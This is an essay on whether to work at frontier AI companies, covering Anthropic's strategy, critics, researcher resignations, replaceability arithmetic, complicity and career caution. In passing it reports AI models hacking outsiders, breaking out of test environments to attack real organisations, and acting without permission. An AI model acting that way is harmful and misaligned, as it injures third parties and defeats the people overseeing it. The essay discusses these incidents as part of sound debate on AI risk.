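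There is evidence that a safety-focused developer can influence its competitors. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and by 2026 eleven other companies had done so. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan costs little, however, and in February Anthropic turned some of its expensive safeguards into recommendations. Karnofsky accepts that only government can bring the risk down to a low level.

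Karnofsky's impartiality is open to question because his wife is Anthropic's president and her shares give him a large financial stake in its success. His description of Anthropic's rivals may also be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules. At least one major rival might therefore respond to a slowdown by slowing down too, although Karnofsky's argument needs only a few strong competitors who would carry on regardless.

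Anthropic's sacrifices are the best evidence against Zarkesh's picture. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei listed some from the previous year, including backing California's law when regulation was unpopular, imposing strict filters on biology, delaying a model called Mythos, clashing with the Pentagon, and putting 5% of the company's stock into a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

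Anthropic has also begun to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said he could extend the pretraining delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

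Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for these steps. They show that Anthropic can slow down without a rule forcing it to, as defenders of the February change said it would remain free to do. But Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts and what counts as enough progress. A six-week delay may also be too short to reduce the company's lead much. Karnofsky would expect other companies to press ahead during those weeks, so their behaviour will be a modest test of his view.

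### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

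The breadth of the coalition is weaker evidence than it looks. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to object to the racing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, better describes what the signatories share. He warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", as quoted by Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. His warning is close to Zarkesh's complaint but harsher.

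The charges against Anthropic vary in strength. Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while working towards it, and Amodei defends this openly. It did weaken its pledges, but the charge that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because it announced the change and explained it at length. Its lobbying record is mixed. Anthropic supported California's law, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than nothing.

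Amodei had answered most of these charges in October. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. But he stood by the strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

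Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and makes a more careful demand in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether the prospect of others building a technology less safely can make it moral to build one that threatens everyone. But he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. A defender of Anthropic can accept this standard, which leaves the question of whether the company has done enough. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that its push for regulation was weaker than its own reasoning required. Since then, Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down.

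Vendrov, who left Anthropic in 2023, takes a bleaker view in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026). He thinks the company gathers power by any means that do not make it look like the bad guys to itself or others. He accepts that its sacrifices are real and that many of its staff sincerely want to do good. But on his view any sacrifice can be explained as concern for appearances, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could prove him wrong short of leaving the frontier of AI development.

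### How far the comparison with FTX goes

These critics accuse Anthropic of recklessness and hypocrisy rather than theft or fraud. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks in a prospectus, so anyone who buys Anthropic's shares has had the chance to read about the danger, whereas FTX's customers had only Bankman-Fried's false assurances.

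FTX failed the test of whether a plan would still work if the people affected heard the reasoning behind it, and Anthropic does much better. But people can know about a risk without agreeing to it. An FTX customer who learned the truth in time could withdraw her money, while someone convinced by Amodei's warnings can't opt out of the risks from powerful AI built by Anthropic and its rivals. She can only ask her government to act, so it matters a great deal how the companies lobby.

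Gains and losses are also distributed differently at FTX and Anthropic. When FTX gambled with deposits, the exchange kept the winnings and the customers bore the losses. If Anthropic's argument is right, its work lowers everyone's risk, and people who were never asked might well have agreed to it. Anthropic would then resemble the rescuer whose riskier attempt gives each trapped person a better chance. If the argument is wrong, those people are in more danger, while Anthropic's founders and staff have become very rich. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares reduces their personal gain, though it may not remove the bias.

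FTX's bankruptcy estate could repay its customers, at least in part, but nobody could compensate the victims of an AI disaster that killed most people. If Anthropic were wrong that building risky AI makes the world safer, the mistake would also be harder to catch beforehand. An auditor could have found FTX's shortfall by comparing what it held with what it owed, but there is no way to look up how dangerous AI would be if Anthropic had never existed.

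## Working at a frontier AI company

Someone offered a job at a frontier AI company faces a narrower question than its founders did. The company will carry on whatever she decides, so she has to work out what difference one more employee would make. People who agree that AI might kill everyone have given opposite answers.

### Replaceability applies to the good as well as the harm

Take a researcher whose work at such a company would do good worth 10 and harm worth 12. She might catch dangerous behaviour in new models while also helping the company build them faster. Counted in full, the job does more harm than good, by 2. But the company would build its models without her, so she decides that only a tenth of the harm really depends on her. Few other candidates care about safety as much as she does, so she credits herself with half the good:

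0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = +3.8

The job now looks worth taking. But somebody else might have done most of the safety work too, and she may be a gifted engineer who would speed the company up more than the next candidate. If the shares are the other way round, the result is

0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −5

If she discounts the good and the harm equally, the job still does net harm, however replaceable she is. Counting half of each gives a net effect of −1, and counting a tenth gives −0.2. The job does net good only if the share of the good that depends on her is more than 1.2 times the share of the harm that depends on her (12 ÷ 10).

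An employee's good effects can sometimes depend on her even though the harm would have happened without her. A company that has decided to release a model may release it whoever runs the safety tests, but a careful tester could find a fault that a careless one would miss. This claim is harder to believe when the same skill produces both effects. An engineer who finds a better way to make models follow instructions makes them safer and easier to sell. She can't count the safety as her own contribution while assuming that someone else in her job would have produced the same sales. She would also like the favourable estimate to be true, which is a reason to distrust it.

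80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) treats replaceability as a weak excuse for harmful work, partly because the person who gets the job will probably do more harm than the next candidate would have. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest these companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit adds to the total work done. According to the guide, replaceability is usually too hard to model to matter much in the decision.

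A related excuse is that the field is so large that one more person hardly counts. An anonymous adviser whom the guide quotes points out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only one part in 6,000. But suppose that the work of the whole field adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 6,000th of that is

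8,000,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 13,000 expected deaths

The adviser mainly argued that a safety-minded person could learn enough in such a job to do much more good later. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument has some merit but is wary of it, because people can also use it to justify unethical acts. It recommends trying hard to gain the experience elsewhere.

### Capabilities roles and safety roles

Jobs within a single company vary greatly in how much harm they do and how much of that harm depends on who does the job. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies mainly speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world, leaving less time to make it safe. These include capabilities work and the sales, marketing and fundraising that pay for it. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding work that mainly speeds up this progress, though it allows exceptions.

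| Kind of work | How it affects the pace | 80,000 Hours' view |
|---|---|---|
| Information security, such as protecting models from theft | Probably little | Likely to be good even at an irresponsible company |
| Alignment research | Obedient models are more useful, so it can speed things up | Often reduces risk overall, though people dispute which research does |
| Fine-tuning and products | Mostly indirectly, by attracting investment | Less direct acceleration than training larger models, but avoid it unless you strongly trust the company |
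| Training larger models | Probably the most | Avoid it unless you strongly trust the company |
| Sales, communications and fundraising | Indirectly, by making the company successful | Avoid it unless you strongly trust the company |

Alignment research can also advance AI capabilities, so someone who joins a safety team can still do capabilities work in effect. The guide's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It made models easier to control, and arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try out for other ones.

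Some people argue that speeding up AI research can reduce risk. If research slows while the world keeps building computers, a later breakthrough could use all that computing power at once, leaving society less time to adapt. An unusually responsible company could also reduce risk by moving faster than careless ones. Either argument could justify capabilities work, but only if the researcher is right about the whole industry, while a security engineer only needs to be right that the model should be protected from theft.

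80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies. Its 2023 summary of the advantages said that "many" roles could reduce risk and that an employee might shape the company's approach to governance. The current version says "some" roles, and adds that hoping to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more worried. Altman had returned to OpenAI after the board dismissed him, and senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly because the company withheld computing power it had publicly promised them. Until May 2024, OpenAI had also used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it.

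The overall verdict is still "it's complicated", and the guide says such a job is the best option for some readers. Its last substantial update was in August 2024, so its comparison of the companies is out of date. For instance, it praises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded its largest funder.

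Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has directed more of its readers towards AI. In July 2026 it stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the year's progress had convinced the author that work on transformative AI now had much more expected impact than work in those areas. Much of the AI work is in governments and nonprofits, so the change isn't advice to join a frontier company, but more readers will have to decide whether to join one.

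### Carlsmith's case for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and led its research on how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it could go. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the specification for how its model Claude should think and behave. In his essay about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he answers the usual objections to such jobs one by one and concedes a surprising amount.

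Carlsmith first questions how useful the work itself is. If AI destroys humanity, it will probably be because a system disobeyed its specification, so improving the specification may not help much. He gives this some weight, but replies that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, just as King Midas was harmed by getting what he asked for. He also thinks his background suits him unusually well to the job, which in the arithmetic above means claiming a large share of the good.

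A more common objection is that Anthropic does net harm by speeding up the race, and that nobody should work for such a company. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a company at the frontier can do good that outsiders can't, such as sharing evidence of danger, and he expects Anthropic to do more of it than its rivals. The AI industry seems worse to him without Anthropic, but he admits that this comparison may mislead, because it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

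Others share part of this view. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it matters. Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on this argument. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there.

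Some people think the priority is to slow or stop frontier AI development, and that this is easier from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause only provides time, and someone has to use it to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that people inside a company can also help bring about restraint, for example by publishing evidence of danger.

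He has a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. This could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field exposed if Anthropic fails. He calls it a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". He argues that his particular job is much better done at Anthropic than elsewhere, and that working with many like-minded colleagues has some benefits.

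Employees may also lose the freedom to speak. Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his own work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He still expects informal pressure and confidential information to limit what he writes, and says that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

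The job could change what Carlsmith believes as well as what he says. His colleagues will mostly share one outlook, and a salary and shares would give him a reason to want the company to succeed. He plans to keep in touch with people who disagree, and to live so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value. He doesn't promise to keep his present views, because he has no strong reason to distrust what he may learn.

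The lawsuit experiments suggest that knowing about this bias will not protect him much. He is better protected by having published many of his views on AI before he had any stake in Anthropic. If he later becomes more relaxed about the danger, other people can compare what he writes with the earlier work and judge whether he has given a good reason for the change.

Finally, when someone well known for warning about the risks joins a company, the company looks more trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that his move carries some endorsement of Anthropic, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. He wrote the essay partly to limit that endorsement, and lists his disagreements with the company. He is much more worried than the typical person there about AI that turns against humanity, and he might push harder for regulation.

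He thinks the technology has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic causes the disaster or plays an important part in it. He says no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, and he thinks a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence now.

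Greg Colbourn commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". His reaction is understandable, but Carlsmith's position is consistent. Carlsmith thinks that everyone should stop, that not everyone will, and that in the meantime someone should be trying to make the systems safer, just as a doctor can treat the wounded while thinking the war should end.

Carlsmith's position is weakest on when to give up. He says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make that the right decision. The essay doesn't give any, so Carlsmith will have to recognise that time while working for the company, when the pressures he describes will be strongest. He says he hopes to admit it and leave if he concludes the job is a mistake.

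### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon did pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a public statement, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

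Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners and because of what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. His evidence therefore concerns incentives rather than misconduct. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure.

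He had less to gain from his warning than most insiders, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have become his, though he still had equity in OpenAI. His smaller stake helps answer the common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. By the next day the statement had more than 115 million views, according to Mills, and it probably reached far more people than he could have reached as an employee.

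In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon described to Booth (2026) "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among the colleagues who remained. He said they accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

Each of these researchers assumes that someone else would do her work if she left, and treats the race as fixed. But the race consists largely of their work, so they cannot all be right that it would go on without them. Coxon asks researchers whether they should keep going because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He is optimistic that American companies can agree on a pace, partly because models have recently broken out of test environments and attacked real organisations. He also thinks that preventing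 a global race may need costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon did capabilities work, so by its rule of thumb 80,000 Hours would already have advised against his job unless he trusted the company. Joe Benton is a harder case because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many people he knows in such teams feel trapped in a race, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves" if they continue.

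Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He thinks that holding AI progress at its current pace, instead of letting it accelerate as the companies plan, could be a success. But he thinks politicians will not act while outsiders can't see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report near-misses and submit to independent assessments.

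Carlsmith counts sharing evidence of danger among the good things a frontier company can do, and Benton argues that the public also needs evidence from people the company does not employ. Insiders see more than outsiders but have more reason to hide what they see, so the two kinds of work depend on each other. If METR's staff had no access to the companies' models, Benton would have little to assess.

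His choice also brings in what the person would do otherwise, which the replaceability sum leaves out. Suppose the researcher who got +3.8 could take an outside job that does good worth 8 and no harm, and that half of that good depends on her. That job is worth +4, so she should take it even if her estimate for the AI company was right. Carlsmith similarly expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he decided the job was unethical.

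Not everyone who leaves has such a good alternative. *New York* magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, describes one plan as quitting, then probably telling everyone, with no idea what came next. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. According to Huxiu, they knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some said their managers listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing.

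Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, went further than any of them in October by asking others to follow. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He begins by admitting that for a long time he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he writes. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, when he realised that AI had advanced much faster than he had assumed.

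Bengio rejects both the argument that America must beat China and each company's belief that only it will use the technology morally. He thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In January he had told Fortune (2026) that many company leaders shared his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good with AI.

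He says he isn't judging people who stay, and concedes that they have good reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. He asks them only to think honestly about whether their work is helping to bring humanity closer to disaster. But he also says bluntly that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave.

Bengio is also recruiting, for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His advice may still be right, but his readers should discount it a little, as they would a company recruiter's. His confession shows that a brilliant and well-meaning scientist can deceive himself for years, but not that the people he is writing to are doing so.

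Another problem with the letter is that if only people who prioritise safety follow it, the companies will keep the employees least likely to object to a dangerous release, as Karnofsky feared. Pretraining researchers would have more effect if they left in large numbers. A company can replace one researcher with the next-best candidate, but it will struggle to replace fifty at once. Someone who leaves alone might therefore prevent a tenth of the harm their work would do, while each person who leaves as part of a large group might prevent far more. OpenAI's staff showed this kind of power in 2023, when their threat to leave together got the chief executive reinstated within days.

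### Replies from people who stayed

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic replied to Coxon in public, and neither disputed his account of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

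These replies are good evidence that the leavers have not exaggerated what insiders believe. They also show that senior staff can say alarming things in public weeks before their employer sells shares, so Carlsmith's fear about restricted speech has not come true for everyone, though junior staff may feel less secure. Neither Hubinger nor Marks gives a full argument for staying in these replies. They disagree with Coxon about what a person should do given the risk, and knowing the size of the risk doesn't settle that question.

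One answer is to press for change from inside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of a pause, but not a pause yet. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, partly in response to the growing concern. But OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Employees seem able to get the companies to take precautions, but less able to change the companies' direction.

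### Complicity

Benton's colleagues fear taking part in a great harm, even though they think someone worse would replace them. This fear is a mistake if people are responsible only for the difference they make. Philosophers who reject this view of responsibility appeal to complicity, a share of responsibility for a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together.

Suppose ten soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed him. No soldier's shot made a difference to whether he died, and if one had refused, the officer would have found a replacement. Measured by marginal effects, no soldier did any harm, but most people would hold each of them responsible for killing him.

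In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams, Hare's critic, described a case even closer to working at an AI company. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since he would slow the research. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer, because it ignores George's convictions about what he should do with his life.

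In a note on complicity in his essay, Carlsmith says that the main consequentialist reason to avoid a harmful institution is that a new employee will usually strengthen whatever it is already doing. An employee who pushes in a better direction can outweigh this and have a good marginal effect. That leaves the questions of whether the job breaks a moral constraint and whether it fits a policy she would want everyone in her position to follow.

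He doesn't work through either question and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are right to work there. An intuition about his friends and future colleagues is weak evidence, but it does count against the claim that nobody may work for a harmful institution. Few people would condemn a nurse who treats prisoners in a brutal jail, even though medical staff help the jail run more smoothly.

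The nurse differs from the soldiers because the jail does not mistreat people through her work. The same reasoning supports distinguishing between roles at AI companies. A pretraining researcher builds the model that may do harm, while a security engineer who protects it from theft does not, even though the company benefits from that protection. Alignment researchers are somewhere in between, because their work makes a model both safer and fit to sell. If a company will not release a model until its safety team approves, the team's approval is part of the release. A member who thinks the model is too dangerous can't excuse signing by saying that someone else would have signed.

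The question about policy is harder for people who stay. Carlsmith uses it to defend Anthropic against the criticism that it should stop racing and hope that others do the same. He argues that some developers intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic would not be choosing for them. That is a fair reply for a company with reckless competitors, but it works less well for a researcher whose colleagues share her fears, as the 1,300 signatures and Coxon's account of resignation suggest many do. Their choices may well be correlated with hers, and if so she is partly choosing for them.

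Staff can also be complicit only if their company is doing wrong. If Anthropic lowers the risk to everyone, as its leaders believe, its staff may be more like rescuers than soldiers. Carlsmith can't rely wholly on this defence, because he thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive, even though he thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world. So he has joined an enterprise he thinks the law should forbid, on the ground that the law doesn't yet forbid it.

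That may be permissible, but it leaves him with more duties than an ordinary employee has. His position would be hard to defend if he kept quiet about the risk or helped his employer fight the rules he wants. Carlsmith has publicly stated the danger and supported restraint in principle, though he says he will not feel obliged to speak out every time he disagrees with Anthropic. 80,000 Hours adds that anyone, in any role, who believes her own work does harm overall has a strong common-sense reason not to do it, even if the same work would get done without her.

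## When caution is justified in career choices

Caution in a career can mean protecting your prospects, deferring to superiors or avoiding harm to others, and these can conflict. "Aim lower and play safe" is therefore too simple a lesson to draw from FTX for people who want their careers to do good, most of whom will never work at a frontier AI company. An Indian district officer who met his sterilisation quota in 1976 protected his career and deferred to his superiors but did serious harm, while a colleague who refused would have had to defy them and risk his pay to avoid that harm.

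### Five meanings of caution

Some people are cautious because they want to be sure of achieving something. 80,000 Hours asks them to compare a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving ten. The riskier option saves 20 lives on average and the safer one nine. Even if the real chance of success is only 5%, the riskier option saves more on average, ten lives against nine. The risk of ruin can justify choosing the safer option, but mainly for donors who supply a large share of a cause's money and for people who could not try again after a failure. Most people choosing a career are in neither position, so the support for this kind of caution is weak.

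The case for caution is strongest when a career choice could seriously harm other people. If a project can do great harm, a small mistake about the odds can make it look worthwhile when it isn't, and founders tend to make that mistake in their own favour. The harm also tends to fall on people who did not choose to take the risk. These reasons don't apply to someone trying to write a great novel, where the worst result is some wasted time, as 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out.

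The case for keeping moral rules is also strong, and it depends little on the stakes. People judge their own case badly when they would gain from an exception, so the moment when breaking a promise looks justified is a bad time to decide whether to break it. Prudent consequentialists, believers in moral constraints and virtue ethicists all accept such rules in practice. The rules also exclude few useful careers, since few require fraud. 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions such as some civil disobedience, but thinks people should probably try other methods first.

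The case for deferring to other people's judgment is narrower. When any one of several people could take a step, the unilateralist's curse is a good reason to listen to informed people who think it would do harm, but hardly a reason to listen to people who only think it would achieve little. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction, advising people to compare notes with others in their field and to drop a project if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm.

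The last kind of caution is a preference for steps that can be reversed. Dalton and Vollmer, discussing accidental harm with other effective altruists, point out that a researcher can retract a mistaken finding but that some other mistakes are much harder to fix. Take a project with an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Committing to it is worth nothing on average. If its founder can stop after the first 2 units of harm, it is worth

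0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = +4

This assumes that she notices the harm and is willing to stop, but people with money and status at stake are slow to do either. The support is therefore moderate and depends on people using the chance to turn back.

### The case for ambition

Wanting to be sure of achieving something is the only reason for caution that counts against ambition itself. People can attempt something that will probably fail and still avoid harm, keep promises, listen to objections and leave themselves a way out.

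Little is lost when an attempt fails without harming anyone, as when someone spends a little time on an unsuccessful grant application. Bill Gates's decision to leave Harvard and start Microsoft was less risky than it looked because, according to 80,000 Hours, he had made sure he could go back. It can also be reasonable for people to be nearly risk-neutral when their donations or work are a small part of what a cause receives.

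Caution can also lead to more deaths. If a thousand people each chose a 90% chance of saving ten lives over a 10% chance of saving 200, they would save 9,000 lives on average instead of 20,000, and nobody would know which 11,000 other people a bolder choice might have saved.

FTX is also a biased sample, since people discuss Bankman-Fried's career mainly because of how it ended. Before the collapse, 80,000 Hours wrote that several thousand people had changed careers on its advice and that one had become a billionaire. Few people have heard of the others. His case can therefore show how a career does harm, but not how often this happens.

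However, a low rate of disaster is reassuring only if the disasters are also limited in size. Defenders of ambition say that a few great successes account for much of the good people do, and a few disasters may likewise account for much of the harm. If 5,000 people took the advice and one of them caused $11 billion of losses, the average loss would be $2.2 million per person, which Kaufman would take about 18 years to give away at $125,000 a year. This is a crude estimate, partly because FTX's customers later got money back.

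### How often altruistic projects do harm

Nobody seems to have counted how often ambitious altruistic careers do serious harm. The nearest evidence comes from other groups, such as crime-prevention programmes. Criminologists who reviewed 574 evaluations of these programmes found harmful effects in 22, about 4%. One of the harmful programmes was Scared Straight, which took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. The programmes had good intentions and modest ambitions, and the figure excludes programmes that nobody evaluated.

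Start-ups resemble FTX more closely. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) searched lawsuits, regulators' announcements and news reports for fraud at American companies founded since 2000 with venture capital. Among those that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had been involved in a detected fraud case. This figure includes some lawsuits that courts dismissed and excludes undiscovered frauds. *YCombinator fraud rates*, a post on the effective altruism forum, makes a rougher estimate for companies worth over $100 million that had come through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups. It finds serious allegations against 1–2% of them, with financial companies over-represented.

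Altruistic founders may be more honest than these founders, or readier to excuse themselves, and neither source shows which. But Dyck and colleagues found that start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. A company's governance predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as its founders' characteristics, such as education, age and experience. Companies that raised their first money when investors were paying high prices in their industry also committed more fraud later.

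The researchers didn't measure what founders believed, so their results don't rule out expected-value reasoning as a cause of fraud. The results also don't prove that control causes fraud, since a founder who means to cheat might insist on control. But the link between control and fraud persisted when the researchers compared the same company at different times, which makes it less likely that dishonest founders seeking control explain the results. The researchers conclude in *Venture capital has a fraud problem*, a summary for the corporate governance institute ECGI, that the main problem is the incentives and constraints around founders rather than who the founders are.

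Suppose about 2% of the thousand long shots, or 20, do serious harm. The long shots are still the better choice overall unless each harmful one causes more than 550 deaths on average (11,000 ÷ 20). A small health charity is unlikely to do that much harm, but a laboratory that let a dangerous virus escape could do far more. How cautious to be therefore depends mostly on the field and the project, and much less on the person's ambition.

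### 80,000 Hours' advice on accidental harm

80,000 Hours likewise thinks the danger varies by field. It considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and well established and people can often measure whether a project works. Policy on transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people still dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves getting rivals to cooperate.

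Harm in such fields can be hard to see. In one of its examples, a first-year medical student starts treating an injured pedestrian, and a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance decides not to. The student helps a little, but the patient ends up worse off than if the student had stayed away. Similarly, a weak project can take staff or donors from a better one, or discourage someone more capable from starting.

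80,000 Hours gives examples of its own mistakes. In its early days it promoted earning to give, especially in finance, partly because the idea got easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, yet many people still think earning to give is its main recommendation. It also thinks that announcing its careers research led others in the movement to delay starting something similar.

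The 80,000 Hours account of Ignaz Semmelweis suggests that someone who is right when everybody else is wrong may still need their cooperation. His colleagues went along with handwashing at first, and infections on his unit fell sharply. Then he lost his position because of miscommunication and hospital politics, and the hospital abandoned the practice. 80,000 Hours thinks that clearer communication and better relationships might have saved thousands of patients.

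80,000 Hours' main advice, as in its article on ambition, is to drop any option that might do great damage. It advises people who can't do that to look for the best arguments against their plan, find colleagues who will stand up to them, and avoid growing too fast, because it is hard to shrink an organisation after hiring many people. It also says newcomers to a field should generally work in it for one to three years before leading anything with high stakes. It describes the attitude it wants as "ambitious but not aggressive."

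80,000 Hours (2023) says that after FTX collapsed it expanded its warnings about harm, put more weight on character and on respecting a range of values, and toned down its language about maximising. It became more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, without ruling it out, and began to vet the people it features more carefully. It also removed founding new projects from its top-priority careers, partly because there was less money to fund them. It thinks that Bankman-Fried was unusually willing to maximise naively, and that this plausibly contributed to the decisions behind the collapse.

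The earlier version of its article on ambition gave start-ups and investing as examples of fields where the risk is "naturally capped", since normally the worst that can happen is that investors lose what they put in. The current version no longer includes that passage or lists "become a billionaire" among the achievements readers might aim for. It warns that people who succeed in finance or politics may be corrupted by their new power, and should set up safeguards.

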